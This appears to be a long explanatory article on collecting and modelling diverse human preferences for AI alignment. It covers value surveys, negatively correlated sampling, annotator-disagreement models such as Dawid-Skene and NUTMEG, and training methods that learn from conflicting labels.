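For the survey, YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, which included "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Participants chose their favourite of four responses to each prompt.

Llama wrote all the responses, one of which was its default reply. For the others, the researchers asked it for replies from different perspectives on a value dimension and picked three by hand, one for each end of the dimension and one balanced between them. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, which are traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values. The rest concerned individualism or gender roles. The researchers chose this emphasis after a smaller study with about 200 people per country, who could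 write their own reply if none of the options suited them. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions stood out in what people wrote.

To score a participant, the researchers counted a secular-rational choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and took the average. Someone who made two secular choices, one balanced and one traditional would score 0.625. They scored the other dimension the same way, with self-expression as 1 and survival as 0.

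They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced reply that people had seen. On the hand-picked replies, its judgements matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

People's scores centred on the middle and spread widely in every country, while the models' English answers fell almost entirely in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension. The other 59% gave replies that were more traditional or more survival-oriented than every model's on at least one dimension.

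The five countries differed surprisingly little on these dimensions when people chose between replies about productivity or travel. Inglehart and Welzel had derived the dimensions from questions about matters such as God, abortion and national pride, on which countries differ a great deal. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect that the countries looked alike because the prompts were everyday and not political. The result is a good reason not to assume that a country's answers to a values survey show what its people want from a chatbot.

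The 41% figure needs some care because it excludes every occasion on which a participant chose Llama's default reply, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers sensibly excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, so counting it would have given that side two of the four options. Including them shifted people's scores towards self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular values. Still, Americans picked the default more often than the other three replies combined, so many of them were evidently happy with it, at least for requests of this kind.

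Leaving out the default also means that each person's score is based on very few choices. A typical American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and chose the default for eight or nine, leaving five or six choices, or about three per dimension. With so few choices, the scores of people who picked at random would also centre on the middle and vary widely, so some of the variation between participants must be chance. Each model's score is an average over many more answers, which makes the models look more uniform than the participants. The survey is better evidence that models rarely write certain kinds of reply than of exactly how many people want them.

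### Why a missing reply is a missing preference

Developers usually produce a set of candidate replies by giving a model the same prompt several times. The replies differ because the model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Zhang, Milli and colleagues examined sets of four such replies. On average across the models, 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional reply and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented reply. Changing the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily produce more varied values.

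A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose an annotator's liking for a reply is *q* + *w* × *s*. Here *q* is the reply's general quality, *s* is 1 if the reply offers spiritual comfort and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is how much she wants that comfort (negative if she would dislike it). Her choice between replies A and B depends on the difference between them:

(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) + *w* × (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)

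If both replies are secular, then *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are both 0 and *w* drops out. A believer with a *w* of 5 and an atheist with a *w* of −5 will make the same choice, so no reward model can infer from it that they differ. A million more comparisons between secular replies would not help. All ten annotators might agree perfectly in the dataset because every reply they compared was secular.

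Asking the model for more replies is an inefficient way to include traditional ones. If each reply has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four includes at least one about 15% of the time, because 1 − 0.96<sup>4</sup> is 0.15. To reach 60%, a developer would need 23 replies per prompt, far more than an annotator could sensibly compare. Using several models does not solve the problem if they all favour the same kind of reply.

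### Negatively correlated sampling

The Meta team's solution is to use negatively correlated sampling instead of generating the replies independently. If a set contains one kind of reply, another of the same kind becomes less likely.

The developer does this with a single instruction, asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values", with a marker at the start of each. The model writes them one after another, so it can take the earlier ones into account. If its first reply to the grieving user is that healing takes time, the second might be about faith or family instead. Software then splits the text at the markers, and the annotator sees four separate replies as usual.

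The one-sentence instruction does not mention religion, tradition or economic security, but it raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented reply from 30% to 53%.

The researchers tested whether the extra variety helps training by comparing three sources of candidate replies to PRISM's prompts: one model sampled independently, the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and one model with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o acted as the annotator and always chose the reply that best fitted one specified value. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices, then had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect on that value.

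The results below are for the smaller of the two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

| Value that the judge preferred | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
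| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Negatively correlated sampling helped even with secular-rational values, which the models already favoured. This follows from the formula above, since a model can't learn to be more secular from four equally secular replies. The technique did not always do better. When the researchers put ten examples of survival-oriented choices in the smaller model's prompt, without training it, its win rate was 43% with examples from negatively correlated sampling and 49% with examples from the original PRISM responses.

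Using one judge for both labelling and testing makes the negative result stronger, because the judge's preferences were far more consistent than any crowd's and the methods still mostly failed to learn them from the independent samples. It would be a weakness if the aim were to measure human values. The researchers acknowledge that their positive result is weaker, since they tested only these two dimensions. Also, a reply that Llama writes to sound traditional may not be what a traditional person would want. A believer who picks it over three secular replies shows only that she prefers it to those three.

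Community Alignment (2025) contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 annotators who were not the people in the YouGov survey. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated replies and a default one; in later turns, all four were negatively correlated. Their instructions were to follow their own opinions and ignore what "the company or others might value", which is at least an attempt to address Lambert's worry that paid workers report the developer's values instead of their own.

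### Asking for a choice, a rating or a reason

Choosing between responses is quick, but the choice doesn't show how strongly someone feels. A believer who strongly prefers a spiritual reply to a secular one produces the same data as a believer who slightly prefers it. PRISM's participants therefore rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. Researchers can derive rankings from ratings, but not the reverse. But using a slider takes more thought, which adds noise, and people may use the same scale differently.

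Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues also asked participants what mattered to them in a language model. Participants broadly agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. The average for whether it should reflect their own values was 54, and the answers varied widely. So people disagree about whether a chatbot should share their values, as well as about which values it should have. Their survey answers were also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for liking particular responses, so a developer who asks the public for general principles may get different guidance from one who asks about actual responses.

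Choices and ratings don't show why someone preferred a reply. Someone may prefer the secular reply to the grieving user because it is secular, or because it is shorter. Annotators for Community Alignment wrote a reason for 44% of their comparisons. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected reasons in a form that a computer can turn into a score. Their data comes from people in 19 countries who took the survey that OpenAI used to revise its Model Spec.

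Each participant saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Participants ranked four responses, which a model had written to reflect different views of the ideal answer. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (very important to avoid) to 10 (very important to meet). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw or rated. After the researchers removed unusable material, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

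To score a response, Hitzig and colleagues first weight each criterion by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, its weight is 6 × 2 = 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If only the person who wrote a criterion rates it, and gives it an 8, its weight is 8 × 1 = 8. Weight grows slowly with the number of raters, so doubling the first criterion's weight to 24 would take 256 people with the same average rating.

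They then add up the values of the criteria a response meets and divide by the highest possible total. Suppose the two criteria above are "acknowledges the user's pain" and "suggests a next step", and that 16 people also gave "tells the user to move on" an average of −5, which makes it worth −10. The highest possible total is 20. A response that only acknowledges the pain scores 12/20, or 0.6. One that does all three things scores 10/20, or 0.5.

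The rule keeps some information about how strongly people feel, but averaging hides disagreement. If eight people rate "offers spiritual comfort" at 10 and another eight rate it at −8, the average is 1, so the criterion is worth 2, a quarter as much as the suggestion that a single person wrote in. That score looks like indifference, even though all 16 people felt strongly. The individual ratings are in the released data, and Hitzig and colleagues encourage other researchers to try different rules.

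To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new ones, who ranked three responses to each of 140 prompts: the original favourite, a rewrite guided by the criteria, and a rewrite aimed at general helpfulness. Individual participants agreed with the scores on which of two responses was better a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order with the full set of criteria and 76% with a shorter "core" set.

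These results are decent for a simple rule, although it predicts a group's judgements much better than an individual's. On the four responses from the original study, agreement with the crowd was only 0.61 for the full set and 0.58 for the core. Hitzig and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because the responses differed.

The core version keeps at most four criteria per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with one another. A language model merges similar criteria and helps with the selection, and people review the results. This process removes most of the conflict between criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include "relevant Islamic context", while another criterion excluded religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version includes criteria for a neutral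 tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but not the request for Islamic context.

Hitzig and colleagues say that the core often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Their validation could not have detected the loss of minority views, because they measured success by agreement with the crowd's combined ranking and with typical participants. A set of criteria can do well on both measures even after dropping everything that only a minority wanted.

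### Who is still missing

All of these projects recruited people who were online, and most needed people who could read English. PluriHarms recruited only Americans. OpenAI says participants in the study behind CoVal had to be able to read English. Even Community Alignment gave its instructions in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the company managing them could check the quality. An internet user who spoke only Hindi could have taken part in the YouGov survey, but could not have contributed to the dataset that followed it.

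The Meta researchers report that they struggled to reach other groups too. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help over video calls. In India, 69% of annotators were men and only about 4% were 55 or older. In France, fewer than 7% had no education beyond secondary school. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly balances age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but they could not balance education. They based their targets for age, gender and education on people who already use generative AI, not on the whole population. This is reasonable for a company that wants to serve its customers, but it leaves out people who may start using chatbots later or who are affected by them without using them.

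People who are easy to recruit may also have different opinions than others. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports on teams the company funded to experiment with public input. Most had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. Such a sample could make a model look more acceptable than it is, even if it matched the census on age and gender.

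Many languages have hardly any data, which *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) lists among the main obstacles to aligning models with speakers of those languages. Community Alignment covers five languages but no countries in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid the recruitment problem by using existing interviews. The Integrated Values Survey combines two long-running surveys conducted face to face, so it can include people who have never been online. It has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. For the first release of PLURAL, the researchers selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population by sex, age and education, and kept only the questions about how people ought to live. They then used a language model to generate situations, based on each person's answers and demographic profile, in which someone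 asks a chatbot for advice. Each situation came with one reply that the person would probably prefer and one that they probably wouldn't. This produced about 500,000 synthetic comparisons.

The synthetic replies kept much of the variation in the survey answers. In a test with five countries, a simple statistical model correctly identified a person's country 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the synthetic replies, compared with 20% by chance. Some of that 78% may reflect local details that the language model added after it was given the profile. Llama models trained on one country's comparisons also moved closer to that country's profile in a separate study of cultural values.

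The weakness of this approach is that nobody in the data chose between two chatbot replies. A woman who told an interviewer that religious faith is important to teach children might still want practical advice from a chatbot when she is grieving, and the language model has to predict which reply she would prefer. The YouGov survey suggests that such predictions can be wrong, since the value dimensions that separate countries in face-to-face interviews barely separated them when people chose between everyday replies.

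Agarwal and colleagues asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare the trained models' answers with those of other models. They tended to find the trained models' answers more typical of their country's values, although the question was about the country, not what they wanted themselves. The researchers also trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe but could not run the same test there because Prolific had too few participants in either country.

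## How much disagreement is error, and how much is a real difference?

When several people judge the same item differently, a developer has to decide which disagreements to keep. A majority vote discards minority views that people sincerely hold, but keeping every answer also keeps the careless ones. The classical alternative is to estimate which annotators make mistakes and give their answers less weight.

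### Inferring one hidden truth

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining judgments, such as those of several doctors assessing the same patient. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody can see, and that each annotator has her own error rates. It gives more weight to the answers of more reliable annotators.

Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time call a chatbot's reply "harmful", and one who is right 90% of the time calls it "fine". Before anyone answers, both labels are equally likely. To compare them, multiply the starting probability of each by the chance that these three people would answer as they did:

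- If the reply is harmful: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018
- If the reply is fine: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072

The probability of "harmful" is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.072), or 0.2. A majority vote would have recorded "harmful".

Nobody knows the annotators' error rates in advance, so the method estimates them from the same labels. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The full version allows different error rates for different labels, since a cautious annotator might call many harmless replies harmful but hardly ever miss a harmful one. Xu and Jurgens trace many later methods back to this one, including some that also estimate how difficult each item is.

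This approach works well if there is a correct answer to find, but it can discount people who consistently hold a minority view. Suppose ten annotators compare 100 pairs of replies. In 50 pairs, one reply is obviously clearer and all ten choose it. In the other 50, one reply offers a grieving user secular comfort and the other offers spiritual comfort. The same six annotators always choose the secular reply, and the other four always choose the spiritual one. If the method starts from the majority vote, it scores the six as always right and the four as right half the time. Random guessing between two options would do as well, so the method gives the four no weight.

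It also becomes far too confident. If it estimates that each of the six is 95% accurate, it puts the odds in favour of the secular reply at 19<sup>6</sup>, or about 47 million to one, while the soft label for the same votes is 0.6.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) produced this failure in simulations. They created 150 artificial annotators, about 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and gave each of 500 items five labels. Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three of its successors recovered fewer of the minority's opinions as the two groups' true opinions diverged on more items, but they continued to recover the majority's.

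### Asking the same person twice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, gave American crowdworkers 50 items from each of four tasks, then gave them the same items again two weeks later. Two of the tasks were spotting offensive language and judging sentiment. The other two were linguistic, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sixteen people who completed everything repeated their earlier answer 74.2% of the time, while pairs of them agreed with each other 66.7% of the time.

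Two people gave different answers 33.3% of the time, and the same person, asked again two weeks later, gave a different answer 25.8% of the time. By a rough division, people's inconsistency with themselves accounts for over three-quarters of the disagreement between people, and stable differences between them account for less than a quarter. The gap between the two rates was widest, at 14 points, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually treat as objective. For offensive language it was 6 points.

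The division would probably look different on ordinary data, because Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Their sample of 16 people was also small. They had hoped to use the two measures to identify why people disagreed on each item. If each person labels an item consistently but people disagree with one another, the item would be a matter of perspective. If individuals are inconsistent as well, it would be ambiguous or too hard. To check this, two researchers read and classified the items. They barely agreed with each other on some tasks, and their final classifications did not match the measured pattern.

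Repeating a question shows how stable an annotator's answer is, but not why it changes. An annotator who switches from the secular reply to the spiritual one may have been tired, or she may like both equally, in which case the switch isn't an error. Developers seldom know even how stable the answers are. Among more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

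### Asking people to check their reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators for reasons as well as labels. Four people with training in computational linguistics read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

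In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither", because the first sentence gives only the lowest price. A third saw a contradiction between 5 cents and $5, and the fourth thought that the second sentence followed from the first. On a second reading, both rejected their own reasoning, which left "neither" as the only remaining answer.

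Annotators gave the 500 items 878 labels, counting each distinct label once per item, and 129 of these (14.7%) were errors. One label per item would have made 500, so errors accounted for roughly a third of the 378 extra labels. Removing the errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The items still had 1.5 labels each on average, but they came from a set already known to divide people.

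A stricter test keeps an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. This raised agreement to 0.69 and removed over 60% of the surplus labels. But the test is risky for questions of value because it brings back majority rule. For example, three atheists could reject "faith comforts people" as a reason for choosing the spiritual reply. The test can also keep reasoning that its author has abandoned, as it did with the supposed contradiction between 5 cents and $5.

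Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested quicker ways to find the 129 errors. A random 100 labels would contain about 15 of them. The 100 labels that had been least popular with 100 crowdworkers in an earlier study contained 35, and the 100 whose explanations won the fewest approvals from fellow annotators contained 47. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, did about as well, with 46. An unpopular label is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than an unconvincing explanation, which matters to anyone who filters data by discarding rare answers.

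### Splitting the variation into parts

Chew and colleagues applied a statistical approach from survey research to the same data. In their model, a judgement depends on how people in general understand the item, how this annotator understands it, how hard the item is, the annotator's general habits, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. With enough overlapping judgements, researchers can estimate how much some of these factors vary.

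They applied this to the second round of VariErr, where each annotator judged the explanations. They reasoned that if the labels reflected a single truth, most of the variation should come from some items being harder than others. If people hold truths of their own, most of it should come from differences between annotators, and from particular pairs who regularly accept each other's reasoning.

| Source of variation in whether a judge accepts an explanation | Estimated variance |
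|---|---|
| How strict the judge is | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the explanation | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that this task fits individual truths better than a single shared one. That seems too strong. The largest source of variation is the judges' strictness, and a strict judge and a lenient one may understand the sentences the same way. The best sign of shared interpretation is the effect of particular pairs of explainer and judge, which accounts for only a tenth of the total variation. The 16 pairs also include each annotator judging her own explanations, which could produce a pair effect by itself. With only four annotators, all the estimates except the one for items are also very imprecise. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people might accept each other's reasoning because they share a bad shortcut, and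 they present the result as evidence for real variation, not proof.

The method should be more useful on larger datasets. Its results can help a developer choose a remedy. If hard items cause most of the disagreement, the developer should rewrite the items or the instructions. If differences between annotators cause most of it, better instructions will not help much, and the developer needs to record who gave which answer.

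### Letting groups have different answers

NUTMEG, the method that Ivey and colleagues propose, keeps Dawid and Skene's basic idea but gives each item one true label per group of annotators. It treats each answer as either the true label for the annotator's group or "spam", meaning any answer unrelated to that label, including honest mistakes, and it estimates how often each annotator spams. If a developer registers the four annotators who prefer spiritual comfort as a group, they match their group's label every time and count as reliable. A fifth member who clicked at random would match nobody consistently, so the method would still discount her.

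In the simulations, NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's opinions with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a popular successor to Dawid and Skene's method. But the simulated annotators behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, with two known groups and one true answer in each. On real ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted groups' ratings of politeness better than models trained on the alternatives, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

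The method's weakness is that somebody has to define the groups. If the developer sorts annotators by age and the four believers are spread across every age group, they will be a minority in each one, and the method will again rate them as unreliable. Grouping people by how they answer would avoid this, but people who share a misunderstanding would then form a group too.

### Which characteristics go with disagreement?

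Most datasets have only three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) therefore collected far more for *DICES Dataset*, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations for problems such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. In the other, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

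Before analysing the American ratings, the researchers removed 19 people for poor work, including some who finished suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label. This filter is sensible, but it would also remove someone who sincerely thought all 350 conversations were safe. The group whose members agreed most with one another depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement on a standard measure of reliability, while White raters had the largest share choosing their group's most popular answer.

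*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found 4,554 English social media comments. Each comment received at least three ratings from each of eight world regions. Regions differed most over comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. For instance, majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and two Asian regions did not. A company that hired all its annotators in one region could therefore get the opposite label from the one it would get in another.

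Some of the differences may come from language. Participants could answer "I do not understand this message". Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. People in North America and Oceania are unlikely to understand English comments less well than everyone else, so some participants in other regions probably guessed, and their guesses were counted as judgements.

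The same participants also answered a questionnaire about their moral values. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on this data, reported that differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, countries 2.9% and regions 0.7%. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm or about purity gave higher ratings. Both values also accounted for part of the difference between regions.

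Xu and Jurgens cite this research to support the claim that moral values matter more than geography. The figures firmly support a slightly different claim, that individuals differ much more than countries do. The 39.5% covers everything that makes one person's ratings generally higher than another's, including a habit of using the top of the scale. The measured effect of values was modest. Someone who scored one point above her country's average on caring, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. When the researchers grouped participants by moral outlook for the 2024 paper, one of the six groups was more cohesive than any region, but regions were generally more distinct than moral groups.

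### The ecological fallacy

Davani and colleagues' data also show how misleading it can be to infer an individual's views from a group average, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. Average offensiveness ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and East Asia to 1.19 in the Arab countries. But ratings varied so much within each region that, if they followed bell curves, a random rating from the Arab countries would exceed a random one from Oceania only about 58% of the time, so knowing two annotators' regions would barely help a developer guess which was more easily offended.

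A pattern across group averages can even be the reverse of the pattern among individuals. The sociologist W. S. Robinson, whose 1950 paper Xu and Jurgens cite, found that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Similarly, if chatbot users in religious countries chose spiritual replies more often, this would not prove that religious users were the ones choosing them.

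Annotators' backgrounds are still useful for checking that a panel has not left anyone out, although Xu and Jurgens report that adding them to predictive models may improve the models only slightly.

### How many raters are enough?

All these methods need several judgements per item, and small panels give poor estimates of how a population divides. If seven of ten raters choose the secular reply, the soft label is 0.7, but the true share in the population could plausibly be from 0.40 to 0.89 (the 95% interval from Wilson's formula for small samples). So we can't conclude from this panel that most people prefer the secular reply. With 70 out of 100 raters, the range narrows to between 0.60 and 0.78.

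Small panels also make people look more united than they are. If a population splits 60 to 40, three random raters will all agree 28% of the time (0.6<sup>3</sup> + 0.4<sup>3</sup> = 0.28) and split two to one the rest of the time. The losing side therefore averages 24% of the panel's votes, although the smaller side of the population is 40%. With ten raters, the average is about 35%.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated how much classifier error is unavoidable in a dataset of texts that people had labelled with emotions, with an average of 3.41 annotators per text. Some error is unavoidable because when people disagree about a text, no classifier can always match a randomly chosen annotator. With seven categories of emotion, the estimated rate of unavoidable error ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on how Inoshita corrected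 for the small number of annotators. As a share of the errors that an actual classifier made, the estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. A share above 1 is impossible, since it would mean that the classifier made fewer errors than the minimum.

Annotators' mistakes push the estimate the other way, because they add disagreement unrelated to how people read the text. After allowing for both problems as cautiously as possible, Inoshita claimed only that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. A researcher who relied on a single formula could have reported, depending on which one, that the classifier had plenty of room to improve or no room at all.

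Small panels of raters are most likely to miss the views of small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the annotators, five random raters will include none of its members 59% of the time. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, five labels per item were enough to recover the opinions of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, but a 10% minority needed more than 15. Because collecting that many labels for every item is expensive, Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items, rather than just collecting more labels overall.

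Developers could also save money by assigning extra raters only to items that are likely to divide people. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tested whether a model can identify these items from the text alone, using three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. The predicted spread of ratings correlated with the actual spread at between 0.29 and 0.45. The offensive-language data had only about four ratings per item, so some of its spread was due to chance and no model could have predicted it.

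Zhang and Çöltekin also use an opposition index to distinguish opposing camps from general uncertainty. It takes the smaller of the shares of raters at the low and high ends of the scale, doubles it, and multiplies it by the share who avoided the middle. A joke about Donald Trump and fake news, which three people rated "offensive" and three "not offensive", scores the maximum of 1. If all six had answered "maybe", it would have scored 0. High-scoring items most need a large panel, but they were the hardest for the models to predict, and the models often underestimated how opposed the raters were.

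## How can a model learn from labels that conflict?

After a developer removes the careless answers, the sincere ones still conflict. Some annotators marked the secular reply to the grieving user as better, and others as worse. The classical noise models would reduce these labels to one per item. Four newer approaches train the model on the conflicting labels, and they differ mainly in what the developer has to know about each annotator.

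### Soft labels

The simplest approach is to train on soft labels. Say seven of ten annotators choose the secular reply and three choose the spiritual one, and the model predicts a probability *q* that a person will choose the secular reply. Developers usually measure the error with the cross-entropy loss. For each possible answer, they take the natural logarithm of the model's probability, multiply it by the share of annotators who gave that answer, add up the results and reverse the sign:

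−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

A majority vote replaces 0.7 and 0.3 with 1 and 0, which leaves −ln *q*.

| Model's prediction (*q*) | Loss on the soft label | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

The loss on the soft label is lowest when *q* is 0.70, the actual split. The loss on the majority label keeps falling as *q* approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards predicting that everyone wants the secular reply.

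This method needs several labels per item but no information about who gave them. A developer can skip calculating the shares and train on the ten answers as ten separate examples, because their average loss is the same.

However, a soft label leaves out who gave which answer. Believers might outvote atheists seven to three on one prompt and lose by the same margin on another, and the model would have no way to learn from the labels that the same two groups disagreed both times.

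### One output per annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) gave each annotator a separate output, called a head. A shared language model, BERT, first converts a text *x* into a list of 768 numbers, *h*. Annotator *j*'s head then turns *h* into probabilities for her label:

*p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*y* | *x*) = softmax(*W*<sub>*j*</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>*j*</sub>)

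*W*<sub>*j*</sub> and *b*<sub>*j*</sub> are weights used only for annotator *j*, and softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The loss for each text is the sum of −ln *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*y*<sub>*j*</sub> | *x*) over the annotators who labelled it, so nobody has to label every text.

They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. To get one answer per post, they took a vote among all 18 heads. The vote matched the human majority with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. (F1 runs from 0 to 100, and both missed hate speech and false alarms lower it.) Training took 22.3 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the majority-label model.

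A model predicts majority votes better when it trains on each annotator's labels instead of the majority labels, probably because each person's labels are more consistent. When different people judge different posts, three annotators might find a phrase hateful in one post, and another three might find the same phrase harmless elsewhere.

The spread of the heads' predictions also followed the actual disagreement among annotators more closely than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty did.

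The weakness is that each annotator has to label a lot of text. On Gab, annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. In a second dataset, which covered emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators labelled fewer than 1,000 texts, and the separate heads beat majority training on only two of six emotions. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues dropped those 29 people, the heads did better on four of the six, though by margins within the normal variation between runs.

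A model needs fewer labels per person if annotators share heads. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one component per group, and it reports better results than both majority voting and individual modelling. In the example of the grieving user, this method could pool the believers' labels without anyone asking about their religion.

### Annotator embeddings

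Another solution is to describe each annotator with a short list of numbers, called an embedding, that the model learns during training. Xu and Jurgens give the general form:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *j*) = softmax(φ(*h*, *e*<sub>*j*</sub>))

Here *e*<sub>*j*</sub> is the annotator's embedding and φ is a small network shared by all annotators. In the simplest version, each annotator has one number, *e*, each prompt has one number, *v*, and the chance of choosing the spiritual reply is 1/(1 + exp(−*e* × *v*)). Suppose a believer has an *e* of 2 and an atheist has an *e* of −2. On the prompt about a loss, *v* is 1, so the believer chooses the spiritual reply with probability 0.88 and the atheist with probability 0.12. On a prompt where faith makes no difference, *v* is 0 and both probabilities are 0.5. The model learns a value of *e* that helps predict each person's choices, without being told that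 *e* stands for faith.

Because φ learns from everyone's labels, each person can label far fewer items. This makes embeddings practical for crowds of thousands who each label a few dozen items, but someone who has labelled nothing has no embedding.

### Past labels in the prompt

The newest approach stores nothing about the annotator inside the model. The developer puts some of her past labels in a language model's prompt, followed by a new item, and reads off the probability of each possible answer:

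*p*(*y* | *x*, (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>), …, (*x*<sub>*n*</sub>, *y*<sub>*n*</sub>))

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as many of each annotator's past labels as fitted into the prompt, about 16 to 35. They had first prepared the model with Spectrum Tuning, then trained it on sequences that each contained one annotator's labels, to teach it to adapt to individual annotators.

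The model's accuracy depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. On a task where annotators rated how similar two questions were, the average error rose from 0.119 to 0.216 when the prompt contained only one past label. This happened even though the model had already trained on these annotators' labels and the prompt identified which annotator to predict.

In principle, a new annotator can be added without retraining once she has labelled a few items. But the long prompts make the model slow to run. Predicting about 18,700 labels took 23.5 hours on one high-end processor, although Sorensen and Choi had not tried to make this efficient.

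### Choosing a jury

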